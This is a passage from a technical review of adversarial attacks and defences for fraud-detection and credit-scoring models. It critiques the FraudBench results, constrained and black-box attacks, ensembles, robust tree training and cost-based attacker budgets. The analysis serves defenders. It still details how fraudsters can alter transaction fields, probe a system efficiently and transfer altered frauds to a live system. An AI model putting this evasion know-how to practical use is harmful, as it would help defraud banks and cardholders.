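| C2 | The attack repairs the record after every step | Mutable fields only |

FraudBench counts how many predictions the attack flips, and how many of the flipped records are valid. The count of flips includes legitimate payments that the model starts to flag, which no fraudster wants, so it overstates the number of frauds that get through.

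### The instalment rule

The strictest rule in the benchmark links the monthly instalment of a loan to its amount, its monthly interest rate r and its term of t months:

instalment = amount · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14 dollars. If the borrower asks for 9,000 dollars instead, the instalment has to fall to 298.93 dollars.

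Under Protocol A, the attack changes the amount and the instalment independently. If loan amounts have a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars, instalments have one of 250 dollars, and ε = 0.1, the attack can lower the amount by 1,000 dollars to 9,000 and the instalment by 25 dollars to 307.14. An input check that recalculates the instalment rejects this record because the instalment is 8.21 dollars too high. Raising the instalment by 25 dollars instead would increase the mismatch.

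Under C1, the attack replaces the instalment with 298.93 after the step and computes the next gradient from the corrected record. This is also closer to how a loan application works, since the lender's software calculates the instalment and a borrower who changes the amount gets a consistent record without knowing the formula.

### How much protection a filter gives

The next table shows the results for the undefended neural network, averaged over the three seeds. Protocols A and B share a column of valid flips because they use the same altered records.

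| Dataset | PR-AUC, unaltered | PR-AUC, A | PR-AUC, C1 | PR-AUC, C2 | Valid flips, A and B | Valid flips, C1 | Valid flips, C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.412 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.440 | 0.501 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On LCLD, a filter stops nearly all attacks that ignore the rules, leaving 3.7 successful records. An attack that follows the rules and changes only mutable fields produces 2,832.3. A lender who judged the network by the filtered attack would greatly overestimate its robustness, because that attack failed by producing records with impossible instalments.

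The filtered PR-AUC is even more misleading. Zeng and colleagues describe it as the score on only the valid altered records. Yet almost none of the altered records in IEEE-CIS and Sparkov were valid, and the filtered scores match those on unaltered data to three decimal places. The calculation must have replaced each rejected record with its original. The filtered PR-AUC is therefore close to an ordinary test score and gives almost no information about robustness.

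Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, had already found the same problem on their own version of the Lending Club data. Ordinary PGD fooled their neural network on 22.20% of the defaults they attacked, but none of the altered records was valid. They then used a mathematical solver to look for valid records close to the altered ones. It found them for 2.43% of the loans, but none fooled the network. A genetic search that looked for a wrong decision, a small change and a valid record at the same time succeeded on 97.48%.

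The 3.7 valid flips also come from an attacker who takes unusually little care to keep records valid. The published version of CAPGD penalises rule violations and repairs the record after every step, so FraudBench's Protocol A must have run it without either feature. Simonetto (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, measured the effect of removing only the repair. Without it, TabNet caught 30.4% of Lending Club defaults under attack, up from 6.3%, and TabTransformer caught 38.3%, up from 27.1%. An attacker who takes some account of the rules does much better than Protocol A's results suggest, even without exact repairs.

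More rules make an attack harder. Simonetto tested this on network traffic from infected computers, where 324 inequalities relate statistics such as the minimum and maximum for each port. When the gradient attack had to obey a tenth of these rules, TabNet caught 43.0% of malicious connections. With half of the rules it caught 84.5%, and with all of them 95.3%, almost the same as without an attack. But when Simonetto added a genetic search, TabNet caught nothing in any of the three cases. VIME, another network, did somewhat better against the search as the number of rules grew, catching 0.6%, 8.3% and 19.0%.

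A bank should still run such a filter, because it takes few resources, also catches honest mistakes, and forces an attacker to find a valid combination of values. But the bank should measure its model's robustness with an attack that passes the filter.

### Why restricting the attacker helps on payments but not on loans

On IEEE-CIS, limiting the attack to mutable fields reduces valid flips from 93.7 to 4.3, and PR-AUC returns almost to its value on unaltered data. On LCLD, the same limit leaves PR-AUC at 0.105 and increases the number of valid flips.

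Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on. A borrower states the loan amount, loan purpose and income, which evidently influence the network's score a great deal. In IEEE-CIS, much of the information comes from internal risk features that customers never see, so freezing those features leaves the attacker few useful fields to change.

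The strength of the underlying signal probably matters too. On unaltered loans, the network's PR-AUC is only 0.308, compared with 0.20 for a random ranking, so it can barely tell many borrowers apart and small shifts are enough to reorder them. On IEEE-CIS, it scores 0.433, compared with 0.035 for a random ranking, which leaves more distance between the frauds it recognises and ordinary payments.

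Valid flips on LCLD rose from 2,071.0 under C1 to 2,832.3 under C2 because the restriction made the remaining flips valid, not because the restricted attacker is stronger. Under C1, 73.2% of the flips were valid, which puts the total at about 2,829, almost the same as under C2. The repair on LCLD recalculates the instalment but does not fix violations of other rules, such as the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts. Those rules mostly concern credit-bureau entries, and an attacker who cannot change these entries cannot break the rules.

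The LCLD figure may still be too high. Under the rules that Zeng and colleagues list for these data, only the loan term has to be a single, whole category. If the attack can also change the purpose of the loan, a record that is 90% "debt consolidation" and 10% "car" might count as valid, even though no application form allows that answer.

On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the benchmark has the opposite problem. For each categorical feature, the repair sets the column with the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0. With ε = 0.1, the original category never drops below 0.9 and no other rises above 0.1, so the repair always restores the original. An attacker under C1 or C2 therefore cannot change the type of merchant, even though a real fraudster can shop somewhere else. This probably explains most of the recovery on Sparkov from 0.005 to 0.440, because most of its 75 columns represent categories. A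 more realistic test would let the attack switch a whole category at a time.

Which fields count as mutable is also a judgement, and Zeng and colleagues call their list for IEEE-CIS conservative. A fraudster who makes a few small payments before the large one can change some of the counts and averages that the benchmark treats as fixed, so the 4.3 flips are closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

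### The defences side by side

Zeng and colleagues compared the defences under C2, except on CCFD, which has no rules or mutable fields to define because its columns are mixtures of the original ones. These are the robust PR-AUCs, with the standard deviation over the three seeds:

| Dataset | Protocol | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | A | 0.598 ± 0.262 | 0.580 ± 0.225 | 0.572 ± 0.300 | 0.794 ± 0.074 |
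| IEEE-CIS | C2 | 0.412 ± 0.033 | 0.453 ± 0.023 | 0.367 ± 0.034 | 0.030 ± 0.008 |
| LCLD | C2 | 0.105 ± 0.000 | 0.316 ± 0.004 | 0.105 ± 0.000 | 0.108 ± 0.001 |
| Sparkov | C2 | 0.501 ± 0.033 | 0.577 ± 0.052 | 0.326 ± 0.013 | 0.093 ± 0.015 |

The first three results columns are for the neural network. The ensemble also includes XGBoost and a logistic regression, so its column mixes the effect of averaging with the effect of adding those models.

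### How far to trust the adversarial training results

Adversarial training has the best score on all three datasets with rules, and the result on LCLD is by far the clearest. If a fifth of loans are defaults, a ranking that puts every default below every repaid loan scores about 0.11. The undefended network scored 0.105 under attack, so the attack almost completely reversed its ranking. After adversarial training, the network scored 0.316 under attack, slightly more than the undefended network scored on unaltered loans.

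Such a complete recovery is plausible on these data. In the linear theory, adversarial training drops features that differ between classes by less than 2ε, which is a fifth of a standard deviation here. Many fields in a loan application may well differ by less than that between people who repay and people who default. A network that gave no weight to those fields would lose little accuracy and leave the attacker with few useful changes.

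The evidence on the two fraud datasets is weaker. The gains are 0.041 on IEEE-CIS and 0.076 on Sparkov, about 1.8 and 2.1 times their standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. With only three runs per setting, neither gain is conclusive. The defences used the same data split within each seed, so comparing them seed by seed would measure the gains more precisely than comparing the averages.

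The gain on IEEE-CIS is also odd because it exceeds the loss caused by the attack. The C2 attack lowered the undefended network's PR-AUC by only 0.021, and adversarial training then raised it by 0.041. Unless the excess is noise, it must have come from something else, most likely better performance on ordinary payments, since adversarial training also acts as a regulariser. If so, dropout or a weight penalty might have produced part of the same gain with much less computation. Zeng and colleagues' tables give no score for the adversarially trained network on unaltered records, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

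FraudBench trains each model and then generates the attack for it, which avoids the main weakness of the Lending Club grid by Niewzwaag and colleagues. However, the adversarially trained network was both trained and tested on CAPGD examples with the same budget. The black-box results cover only undefended models, so the benchmark doesn't test this network against a different kind of attack.

A different attack could change the results considerably. On the network-traffic data, Simonetto found that CAPGD alone did not reduce TabNet's detection rate of 96.1%, while the full attack, which includes a genetic search, reduced it to zero. Running Square Attack or a genetic search on the adversarially trained networks would be a simple addition to the benchmark.

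### Why clipping did not help

Clipping numeric values at three standard deviations from the mean never improved robust PR-AUC. It made no difference on LCLD and lowered the average score on the other datasets.

An attack with ε = 0.1 hardly ever pushes a value past the limit of 3.0 standard deviations. A payment 1.0 standard deviations above the average moves to 1.1 at most, so the check has no effect. Only values that start between 2.9 and 3.0 standard deviations from the average can cross the limit during the attack. In normally distributed data, that is about one value in a thousand. Financial amounts have longer tails, but few will lie in such a narrow band.

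Clipping neutralises the attack on values already far outside the limit. If a payment is five standard deviations above the average, lowering it to 4.9 changes nothing, because the check sets both values to 3. But clipping also erases the difference between an unusual payment and an extreme one. If payments average 70 euros with a standard deviation of 150 euros, the limit is 520 euros, and payments of 600 and 1,500 euros both become 520. If the frauds are mostly at the upper end, the model loses one of its best indicators of fraud.

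This loss of information is the most likely reason that PR-AUC on Sparkov fell from 0.501 to 0.326 with clipping. It probably also explains the smaller drop on IEEE-CIS, from 0.412 to 0.367. If the networks were trained on unclipped values and received clipped ones only at decision time, that mismatch could also have contributed to the drops.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to this kind of check, which is meant to catch extreme values, because the attack never produced any. Even so, rewriting a suspicious value looks like a poor choice for a fraud model. A bank could instead send the payment to an investigator, or keep the value and add a column that marks it as extreme.

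### The ensemble and the missing gradient

The ensemble scores best on CCFD and very poorly on the other three datasets. Both results are hard to accept as they stand.

A tenth of CCFD contains about 49 frauds, and a fifth of those is about ten. Moving one of ten frauds from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers PR-AUC by roughly 0.1. The gaps between no defence, adversarial training and clipping are smaller than that, and the ensemble's lead over the undefended network is equivalent to moving about two frauds. CAPGD did not flip any of the undefended network's predictions on CCFD in any run, so there was almost no attack for a defence to stop. The ensemble probably did better because XGBoost ranks these few frauds well regardless of the attack. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds may be too few for this dataset.

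On IEEE-CIS the ensemble scored 0.030, below the 0.035 of a random ranking. The same type of ensemble scored 0.063 when Square Attack could change every field by up to the same ε. Restricting an attacker cannot make the strongest possible attack more damaging, so the two figures must come from different attacks. Zeng and colleagues list Square Attack only for Protocols A and B, and they list only CAPGD for C2. The ensemble column therefore almost certainly comes from CAPGD.

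CAPGD needs a gradient, and XGBoost, one of the ensemble's members, does not have one. Zeng and colleagues do not explain how the attack handled this. It may have followed only the gradients of the neural network and the logistic regression. But under the same restrictions, CAPGD flipped an average of 4.3 of the neural network's predictions and left its PR-AUC at 0.412. It is hard to see how changing the same few mutable fields could make the ensemble rank worse than random. Either the other two members depend on those fields far more heavily than the neural network does, or the run did not apply the restriction. Attacking each member separately under C2 would help decide between these explanations. Until then, the ensemble's scores under C2 are weak evidence against ensembles.

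### Black-box attacks on the three models

Square Attack allows a better comparison of the models because it needs no gradient. It proposes random changes within ε, queries the model for its score and keeps the changes that make the score worse. Each cell gives the PR-AUC under Protocol A, followed by the PR-AUC under Protocol B, after filtering. All the models are undefended.

| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
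|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.651 / 0.651 | 0.774 / 0.774 | 0.728 / 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 / 0.432 | 0.037 / 0.548 | 0.063 / 0.516 |
| LCLD | 0.121 / 0.305 | 0.179 / 0.360 | 0.139 / 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 / 0.625 | 0.109 / 0.678 | 0.074 / 0.507 |

On all four datasets, the ensemble's score under attack lies between those of the neural network and XGBoost, so averaging the models gave roughly average robustness. A bank that wanted a robust model would have done better to use the more robust of the two alone, although that was XGBoost on three datasets and the neural network on IEEE-CIS.

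Zeng and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the models depends on the protocol. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network comes first under Protocol A and last under Protocol B. However, its filtered scores are again almost identical to its scores on unaltered data, so the reversal mostly means that the model with the best ordinary performance was not the most robust, rather than that two measures of robustness disagree.

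XGBoost's score on IEEE-CIS fell from about 0.55 to 0.037, close to that of a random ranking. Only 3.2% of the records were valid after the attack, so the drop is less alarming than it looks for the many fraud teams that use tree models. FraudBench's main lesson is that rules and mutable fields can completely change a result, but Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack under C1 or C2, so this was not tested for XGBoost.

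XGBoost on CCFD scored 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002, about the level of a random ranking, under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions. The small number of frauds cannot explain such a large gap. On the other datasets where Zeng and colleagues tried both attacks, the scores were much closer, at 0.037 and 0.060 on IEEE-CIS and 0.179 and 0.185 on LCLD. The HopSkipJump results come from only two seeds on IEEE-CIS and one on LCLD.

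The two attacks may have produced different results because they made changes of different sizes. HopSkipJump normally starts from a record that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original for as long as the decision stays wrong. This shrinks the change, but the attack has no built-in limit of 0.1. If the benchmark did not impose that limit, the 0.002 under HopSkipJump reflects much larger changes than the 0.774 under Square Attack. If it did, Square Attack badly overestimated XGBoost's robustness on CCFD, perhaps because small changes often leave a tree model's score exactly the same, which gives a random search no information about which changes help. Measuring how far HopSkipJump moved each record would show whether the limit was applied.

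### No test of ordinary regularisation

Zeng and colleagues did not test dropout, weight penalties or early stopping. FraudBench supports adversarial training over clipping, but without those defences it cannot show whether adversarial training beats a well-regularised network. Networks with several dropout rates and weight penalties would be easy to add, because the benchmark already fixes the data splits and the attack for each seed.

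### Extra inputs computed from other fields

A rule can also become part of the model. In their 2021 paper, Simonetto and colleagues proposed adding columns that the lender computes from pairs of existing fields. Each new column z compares two fields with their averages m₁ and m₂ in the training data:

z = 1 if exactly one of the conditions x₁ ≥ m₁ and x₂ ≥ m₂ is true, and z = 0 otherwise

Suppose the average loan is $15,000 and the average income is $75,000. An applicant who earns $70,000 and asks for $16,000 is below average on income and above average on loan amount, so z is 1. If the applicant lowers the request to $14,000, both fields are below average and z becomes 0. An attack that makes this change must also update z, or the record will be invalid. Updating z changes another input to the model, which may undo some of the attack's benefit.

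The column jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient for an attack to exploit. Simonetto and colleagues built the new columns from the most important mutable fields and added fewer than a quarter as many as there were original columns. For the Lending Club data, which has 47 columns, this gives five fields and ten new columns. They report that the models performed about as well on unaltered loans as before.

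They then attacked each defended model directly with the genetic search, assuming that the attacker knew about the new columns. The table gives the share of attacks on defaults that succeeded with a valid record:

| Defence | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.48% | 41.51% |
| Adversarial training | 82.00% | 3.90% |
| Added columns | 80.43% | 19.73% |
| Both | about 77% | 0.77% |

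For the neural network, the added columns and adversarial training were about equally effective, and neither was a strong defence. They did slow the attack, which needed about 100 generations to reach a success rate of 84% against the defended networks, compared with 12 against the undefended one. For the random forest, adversarial training was clearly better than the added columns, although the columns halved the attack's success rate and using both defences reduced it almost to zero.

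The test was harder for adversarial training than for the added columns, which had no comparable mismatch between training and attack. The altered records in the adversarial training data could differ from the originals by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.05, with every column scaled from 0 to 1, but the attack could use a distance of 0.2.

The experiment's distance measure may even have favoured the added columns. Simonetto and colleagues' general definition of distance covers every column of the record, which would include the new ones. If so, flipping a single new column gives a distance of 1, five times the limit. Moving one of the five fields across its average flips four new columns, which gives a distance of 2. The attack could then hardly ever move a field across its average, regardless of how that would have affected the model's score. In reality these flips would not restrict the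 borrower, because the lender computes the columns.

The result on network traffic fits this explanation. The added columns there reduced the attack success rate against a neural network from 100% to zero. With 756 original columns, the same procedure gives 19 fields and 171 new columns, so moving one field across its average flips 18 of them, a distance of about 4.24. The limit in that experiment was 4. A fair test would measure distance only over the fields that the attacker fills in. On the loan data, four in five attacks on the network succeeded even though the defence may have had this advantage, so the true protection could be very small.

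A gradient attack could also get around the jumps. The new columns depend only on which of the five fields are above average, which gives 32 combinations. The columns are constant within each combination, so an attacker can run an ordinary gradient attack inside each one within reach and keep the best result. The earlier constrained gradient attack did not include this search. It succeeded on 9.85% of defaults against the undefended network and on none once the columns were added. Simonetto repeats these results in the 2024 thesis and concedes that an attack designed for the defence might break it.

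## Tree models and ensembles under black-box and transferred attacks

A bank can make PGD, the standard laboratory attack, harder to run by using a tree model, which has no gradient to follow, or by combining the scores of several models. These choices protect the bank only if attackers need the gradient, or if a record altered to fool one model usually fails against the others.

### Attacking a tree model without its gradient

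Cartella and colleagues corrected three attacks (ZOO, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack) for the model's real decision threshold and ran them all against an XGBoost model. HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack need only the model's decisions. A tree model's score changes in jumps, but this did not stop even ZOO, which relies on an estimated gradient.

The number of fields these attacks changed is more informative than their 100% success rate, because they had no fixed budget. HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack succeed whenever they can find an accepted record to start from. Cartella and colleagues assumed that investigators would check ten of the twenty fields in an application. With an ordinary distance measure, Boundary Attack changed 592 checked fields across the 82 bad risks that the model had caught, or about seven in each. With a measure that penalised changes to checked fields more heavily, it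 changed 214, or fewer than three in each. On one application, ZOO changed only the status of the checking account, and the risk score fell from 0.275 to 0.127, below the threshold of 0.192.

The attacks could not change four fields, including age and credit history. A lender can verify several of the other fields, and checking the account status would have exposed that last application. A check for impossible values would not have been enough, because HopSkipJump still worked after its unrealistic values, which made up 87.0% of those it first produced, were corrected.

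They also tested altered records on a live fraud-detection system, which they do not describe for confidentiality reasons. They assumed the attacker had the training data but did not know the type of model. They trained a substitute model, altered 44 fraudulent transactions to fool it, and submitted them to the live system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transactions and accepted six (13.6%) without human review.

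With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%. Cartella and colleagues do not report how many of the 44 originals the system would have accepted unaltered, or how it would have scored random changes. Still, the live score fell in 35 of the 44 attempts, which is more than chance would explain, though it mostly did not fall far enough for acceptance. The attack aimed only to get below the substitute's threshold, and they expect that aiming for a lower score would succeed more often.

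### What a second model adds

For linear models, the effect of averaging is easy to calculate. If K models have weight vectors w₁ to w_K and the bank averages their log-odds, an attacker who can move every feature by ε shifts the result by

ε‖(w₁ + … + w_K)/K‖₁ ≤ (1/K) · Σₖ ε‖wₖ‖₁

The right-hand side is the average of the separate models' shifts. The two sides are equal unless a feature has a positive weight in some models and a negative weight in others. In models trained on the same frauds, a feature's weights will mostly have the same sign, so the average of the models is about as easy to shift as a typical member. This fits FraudBench, where the ensemble's score under a query attack fell between those of its neural network and its XGBoost model.

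Averaging helps more when the models rely on different fields and the attacker can't change all of them. Suppose one model puts a weight of 2 on the payment amount and another puts a weight of 2 on the card's past spending. A fraudster who can move only the amount by 0.5 shifts the first model's log-odds by 1.0, leaves the second's unchanged and shifts the average by 0.5. Averaging is therefore a hedge when a bank does not know which fields a fraudster can change. If it does know, relying on the other fields would be safer, as long as they detect enough fraud.

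The effect of a majority vote depends on whether the models fail on the same records. If an altered fraud has a 20% chance of fooling each of three models, and the failures are independent, it fools at least two of them 10.4% of the time. If each chance is 60%, the vote raises the attacker's success rate slightly, to 64.8%. If the models always fail together, voting changes nothing. Blocking any payment that at least one model flags is safer, because an altered fraud then has to fool all three, which happens 21.6% of the time if each chance is 60% and the failures are independent. However, the bank then also blocks every legitimate payment that any of the models wrongly flags.

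In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how often two models miss the same altered frauds, using CCFD, the card-fraud data with anonymised columns. They attacked a logistic regression with FGSM, using full knowledge of the model, and its recall fell from 92% to 56%. They then gave the 36 altered frauds it missed to a random forest trained on the same data. The forest had caught 95% of unaltered frauds, but it missed 34 of these 36 (94%), even though the attack used no information about it. Blocking every payment flagged by either model would therefore have stopped only two of the 36.

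A random forest combines the votes of many trees, so voting did not help inside the forest either. Fok and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test: both models learned similar boundaries from the shared data, and random sampling of records and features does not protect the trees when an attack shifts all the inputs systematically.

The changes were also very large. FGSM moved every column by 2.2 in that column's own units. That is trivial for the time column, which is in seconds, and for the amount, which in one example fell from 19.73 to 17.53 euros. But the 28 anonymised columns have much smaller scales, and in the last of them 2.2 is several standard deviations. A fraud moved that far in every column may no longer resemble any fraud in the forest's training data, whatever the direction of the move. A simple control would be to add or subtract 2.2 at random in each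 column. If the forest also misclassified most of those records, transfer would explain little of the 94%.

Recall stayed at 56% however far Fok and colleagues raised ε. Rounding is a more likely cause than the one they suggest, that very large changes may move records to places where the changes no longer affect the classification. In a logistic regression, a larger step in the same direction always lowers the score further, so recall should eventually reach zero. But if the model scores a fraud extremely close to 1, the software can compute a gradient of exactly zero, and FGSM then leaves the record unchanged. In that case, the logistic regression is weaker than it appears, and the 36 records are the frauds about which it was least certain. Those frauds may also have been harder for the forest to classify, which would make the measured transfer rate higher than the rate for frauds in general.

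### A fraudster who learns from each attempt

Most query attacks assume that the attacker can probe the model freely before submitting the real record, but a card fraudster risks losing a stolen card with every probe. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker under this restriction. The simulated fraudster chooses some fields, such as the amount, and may see others that it cannot change, but does not know the card's payment history. A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns only from whether the system accepts each payment, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that worked.

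Lunghi and colleagues compared the learning attacker with several versions of a simpler attack called mimicry, which draws field values from a statistical model of genuine transactions. Mimicry needs a sample of such transactions, whereas the learning attacker starts with no data. The targets were a random forest and a neural network, each with a rule that blocked any payment with a value among the most extreme 10%.

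The table shows the share of frauds accepted over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts, and the share for the best version of mimicry. The simulator generates artificial card payments, and its history fields summarise the past activity of the customer and the payment terminal.

| Data and fields the attacker controls | Model | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
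| Simulator, all fields | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulator, all fields | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulator, all but the history fields | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulator, all but the history fields | Neural network | 79% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| CCFD, all fields | Random forest | 87% | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| CCFD, all fields | Neural network | 87% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
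| CCFD, a quarter of the fields | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| CCFD, a quarter of the fields | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The random forest held up better than the network in most settings, especially when the attacker controlled few fields. Without any attack, 18% of simulator frauds would have passed the forest and 19% the network. When the attacker could not change the history fields, the learned attack raised these shares to 28% for the forest and 97% for the network. On two artificial datasets where the attacker could not change three quarters of the features, the attack succeeded 3% and 7% of the time against the forest, and 96% and 88% against the network.

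A plausible reason is that a neural network can give almost any score to a combination of values absent from its training data. A forest's score is always an average of what its trees learned from training records, and many trees split on fields that the attacker cannot change. This advantage may not extend to boosted trees, which Lunghi and colleagues did not test. On the IEEE-CIS payments in FraudBench, XGBoost did worse than the neural network under a query attack.

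On the simulator, the attack on the network reached 97% when the attacker controlled fewer fields and 89% when it controlled more. The lower figure must reflect slower learning, because an attacker with more control could always do at least as well. An attacker who sets more fields has more combinations to explore and more chances to break the rule on extreme values.

The speed of an attack matters to a bank as much as its final success rate. The figures in the table are running averages, which hide how much the attack improves. When the attacker controlled every simulator field, the forest accepted 15% of the first 300 attempts, 46% of the next 700 and about 88% of the last 3,000. The first thousand attempts included 630 failed payments, each of which could have lost the fraudster a card. A bank that noticed the series of failures, or retrained its model within the first few hundred attempts,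 could have interrupted the attack before it became effective. A bank using the neural network would have had much less time, because 72% of the first 300 attempts against it succeeded.

The simulation left out several obstacles that a real attacker could face. The model never changed, feedback was immediate, and the attack did not handle categorical fields. The datasets also had equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments. Lunghi and colleagues argue that this balance doesn't directly affect the attack but does affect the model under attack, because a bank that sees one fraud in 600 payments trains its model and sets its threshold differently. The comparison between the two models is therefore more reliable than the success rates themselves. As a defence, Lunghi and colleagues are studying classifiers that prioritise features the attacker cannot control or does not know.

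### Training trees for the attacks they will face

Adversarial training needs a fast attack to generate new examples at every step, which is difficult for tree models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, instead changed the way each tree grows. Ordinary training tests many possible splits, such as "amount below 400 euros", and keeps the one that separates the classes best. Their method first asks the user how far an attacker could lower or raise each feature. Records close enough to a threshold for the attacker to push them across it count as uncertain. Training then evaluates each split as if the uncertain records had landed where they do the most damage:

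Gain(j, η) = s(I) − max s(I_L, I_R)

Here j is the feature, η is the threshold, and I is the set of records that reach this point in the tree. The score s measures how mixed the classes are, and the maximum is taken over every way of dividing the uncertain records between the left side, I_L, and the right side, I_R. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide n uncertain records, so the algorithm approximates the maximum by placing the records one at a time on whichever side makes the split worse.

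For example, suppose three legitimate payments are for 50, 120 and 390 euros, three frauds are for 410, 420 and 900 euros, and a fraudster would accept up to 50 euros less. Ordinary training produces a split at 400 euros, which classifies all six correctly, but two of the frauds can be lowered below it, leaving four correct under attack. Robust training produces a split at 255 euros, which wrongly flags the payment of 390 euros, but no fraud can get below it, so five of the six are correct with or without an attack.

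Chen and colleagues tested the method on malicious links posted on Twitter. They used 25 features and grouped changes to each feature into four cost classes. Using more domain names is cheap for a spammer, for instance, while renting more servers that tolerate malicious content is expensive. They measured the lowest total cost at which an attacker could evade each model. For trees, an optimisation program can find this minimum exactly, although it can take up to an hour for one record. The results therefore do not depend on how well an attack searches, as most robustness figures for neural networks do.

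| Training of the boosted trees | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Earlier robust method, same limit of 0.03 for all features | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Earlier robust method, same limit of 0.10 for all features | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Cost-based limits, highest evasion cost | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Cost-based limits, high and medium costs merged | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |

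The costs are in relative units. Chen and colleagues emphasise the 10.6-fold increase, from 0.010 to 0.106. The model in the last row looks like the better choice because it gives almost the same protection with far fewer false alarms. It also beats the earlier method, when that method's limit is 0.03, in every column. Raising that limit to 0.10 increased the evasion cost even further, but the resulting model flagged one legitimate tweet in eight.

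False alarms would matter much more to a bank than to this spam filter, because 44% of the tweets in the test data were malicious, while fraud is far rarer among card payments. Among 100,000 payments with 170 frauds, a false-positive rate of 0.89% produces about 890 false alarms, and 2.65% produces about 2,650. The bank would have to investigate about 1,760 more legitimate payments to make 170 frauds harder to disguise. Part of the difference between the models may come from their size, since the ordinary model had 30 trees of depth 8 and the robust ones had 150 trees of depth 24.

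Assuming a stronger attacker did not always make the trees more robust. As Chen and colleagues widened the assumed attacker's limits in one series of models, the evasion cost peaked at 0.106 and then fell to 0.034. With very wide limits, most records near a split become uncertain, and training may no longer find splits that are both useful and robust. A bank would have to test several settings.

### Budgets in money

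Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, express the attacker's budget in dollars. The total cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its changes:

c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

A budget in euros permits different attacks from a budget in standard deviations. Suppose a fraudster can switch to another email provider for 1 euro, another device for 10 euros or another type of card for 40 euros. A budget of ε = 0.1 lets the attacker shift the payment amount slightly but rules out all three switches. With 15 euros, the attacker can switch both the email provider and the device, but can't afford the other card. Money spent on one switch also reduces what is left for the others, whereas ε limits each column separately.

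A fixed sum still treats a fraud worth 20 euros like one worth 2,000. Kireev and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who goes ahead only if the gain g minus the cost reaches a desired profit τ:

g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

An attacker who wants a profit of 15 euros will spend up to 5 euros on a 20-euro fraud and up to 1,985 euros on a 2,000-euro one. A defence trained against such an attacker concentrates on the payments where the bank could lose most.

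Kireev and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker on the IEEE-CIS payments. The attacker could change only the card type, email domain and device type, at prices the researchers estimated. Averaged over a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and TabNet, the attack succeeded 45.3% of the time with 10 dollars, 56.6% with 30 dollars and 68.2% with no limit. About two thirds of the possible successes therefore needed 10 dollars or less. FraudBench's restricted attack could not have found any of them, because it could not switch a feature from one category to another.

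Kireev and colleagues compared each defence with the simplest alternative, which is to blank out every field that the attacker can change. The attack cannot affect the resulting model, so a more complicated defence is worthwhile only if it is more accurate. On IEEE-CIS, blanking out the three fields lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, where guessing would give 50%. On data about Twitter bots, it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so they tested no other defence there. On home loans, where the positive class is default, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6% because the attacker could change 28 of the 33 fields.

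Adversarial training with a fixed dollar budget worked as long as the attacker spent no more than the bank had assumed. But on IEEE-CIS, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that blanking out the fields was better. On the home-loan data, fixed-budget training gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers and in one case increased their profit. Training against profit-seeking attackers worked better against them, and it worked about as well as fixed-budget training against attackers with a fixed budget. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend it when the bank does not know the attacker's aims.

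For this kind of training, the bank only has to avoid overestimating prices, because a model that withstands an attacker who pays 10 dollars for a change also withstands one who pays 20. If prices fall, the bank has to train the model again.

The defence of Kireev and colleagues works only for differentiable models, so it does not protect the XGBoost model that they attacked. A bank could use its estimates of what each change costs a fraudster to set the limits in the tree-training method of Chen and colleagues, but those limits apply to each feature separately. With a budget of 15 euros, changes that cost 1, 10 and 12 euros are each affordable, but all three together cost 23 euros. The bank would therefore train the trees against an attacker with a larger budget than it expects, and the model would lose accuracy as a result. Tighter limits would avoid this but leave the model unprotected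 against a fraudster who spends the whole 15 euros on one feature.

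## Tests on companies' own transactions and evidence from live systems

In the public datasets, each row is complete before the attack begins. A working fraud system builds each row from the new payment and the customer's history, and a fraudster controls only part of that information. Researchers with access to company data can test attacks and defences under these conditions. The main published results come from the shopping platform Taobao, the fraud-detection company Feedzai and a group at the Politecnico di Milano that used transfers from an Italian bank. The attacks are simulated on real data, so the results show how well the models resist them but not how often fraudsters attempt such attacks.

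### Fake purchases on Taobao

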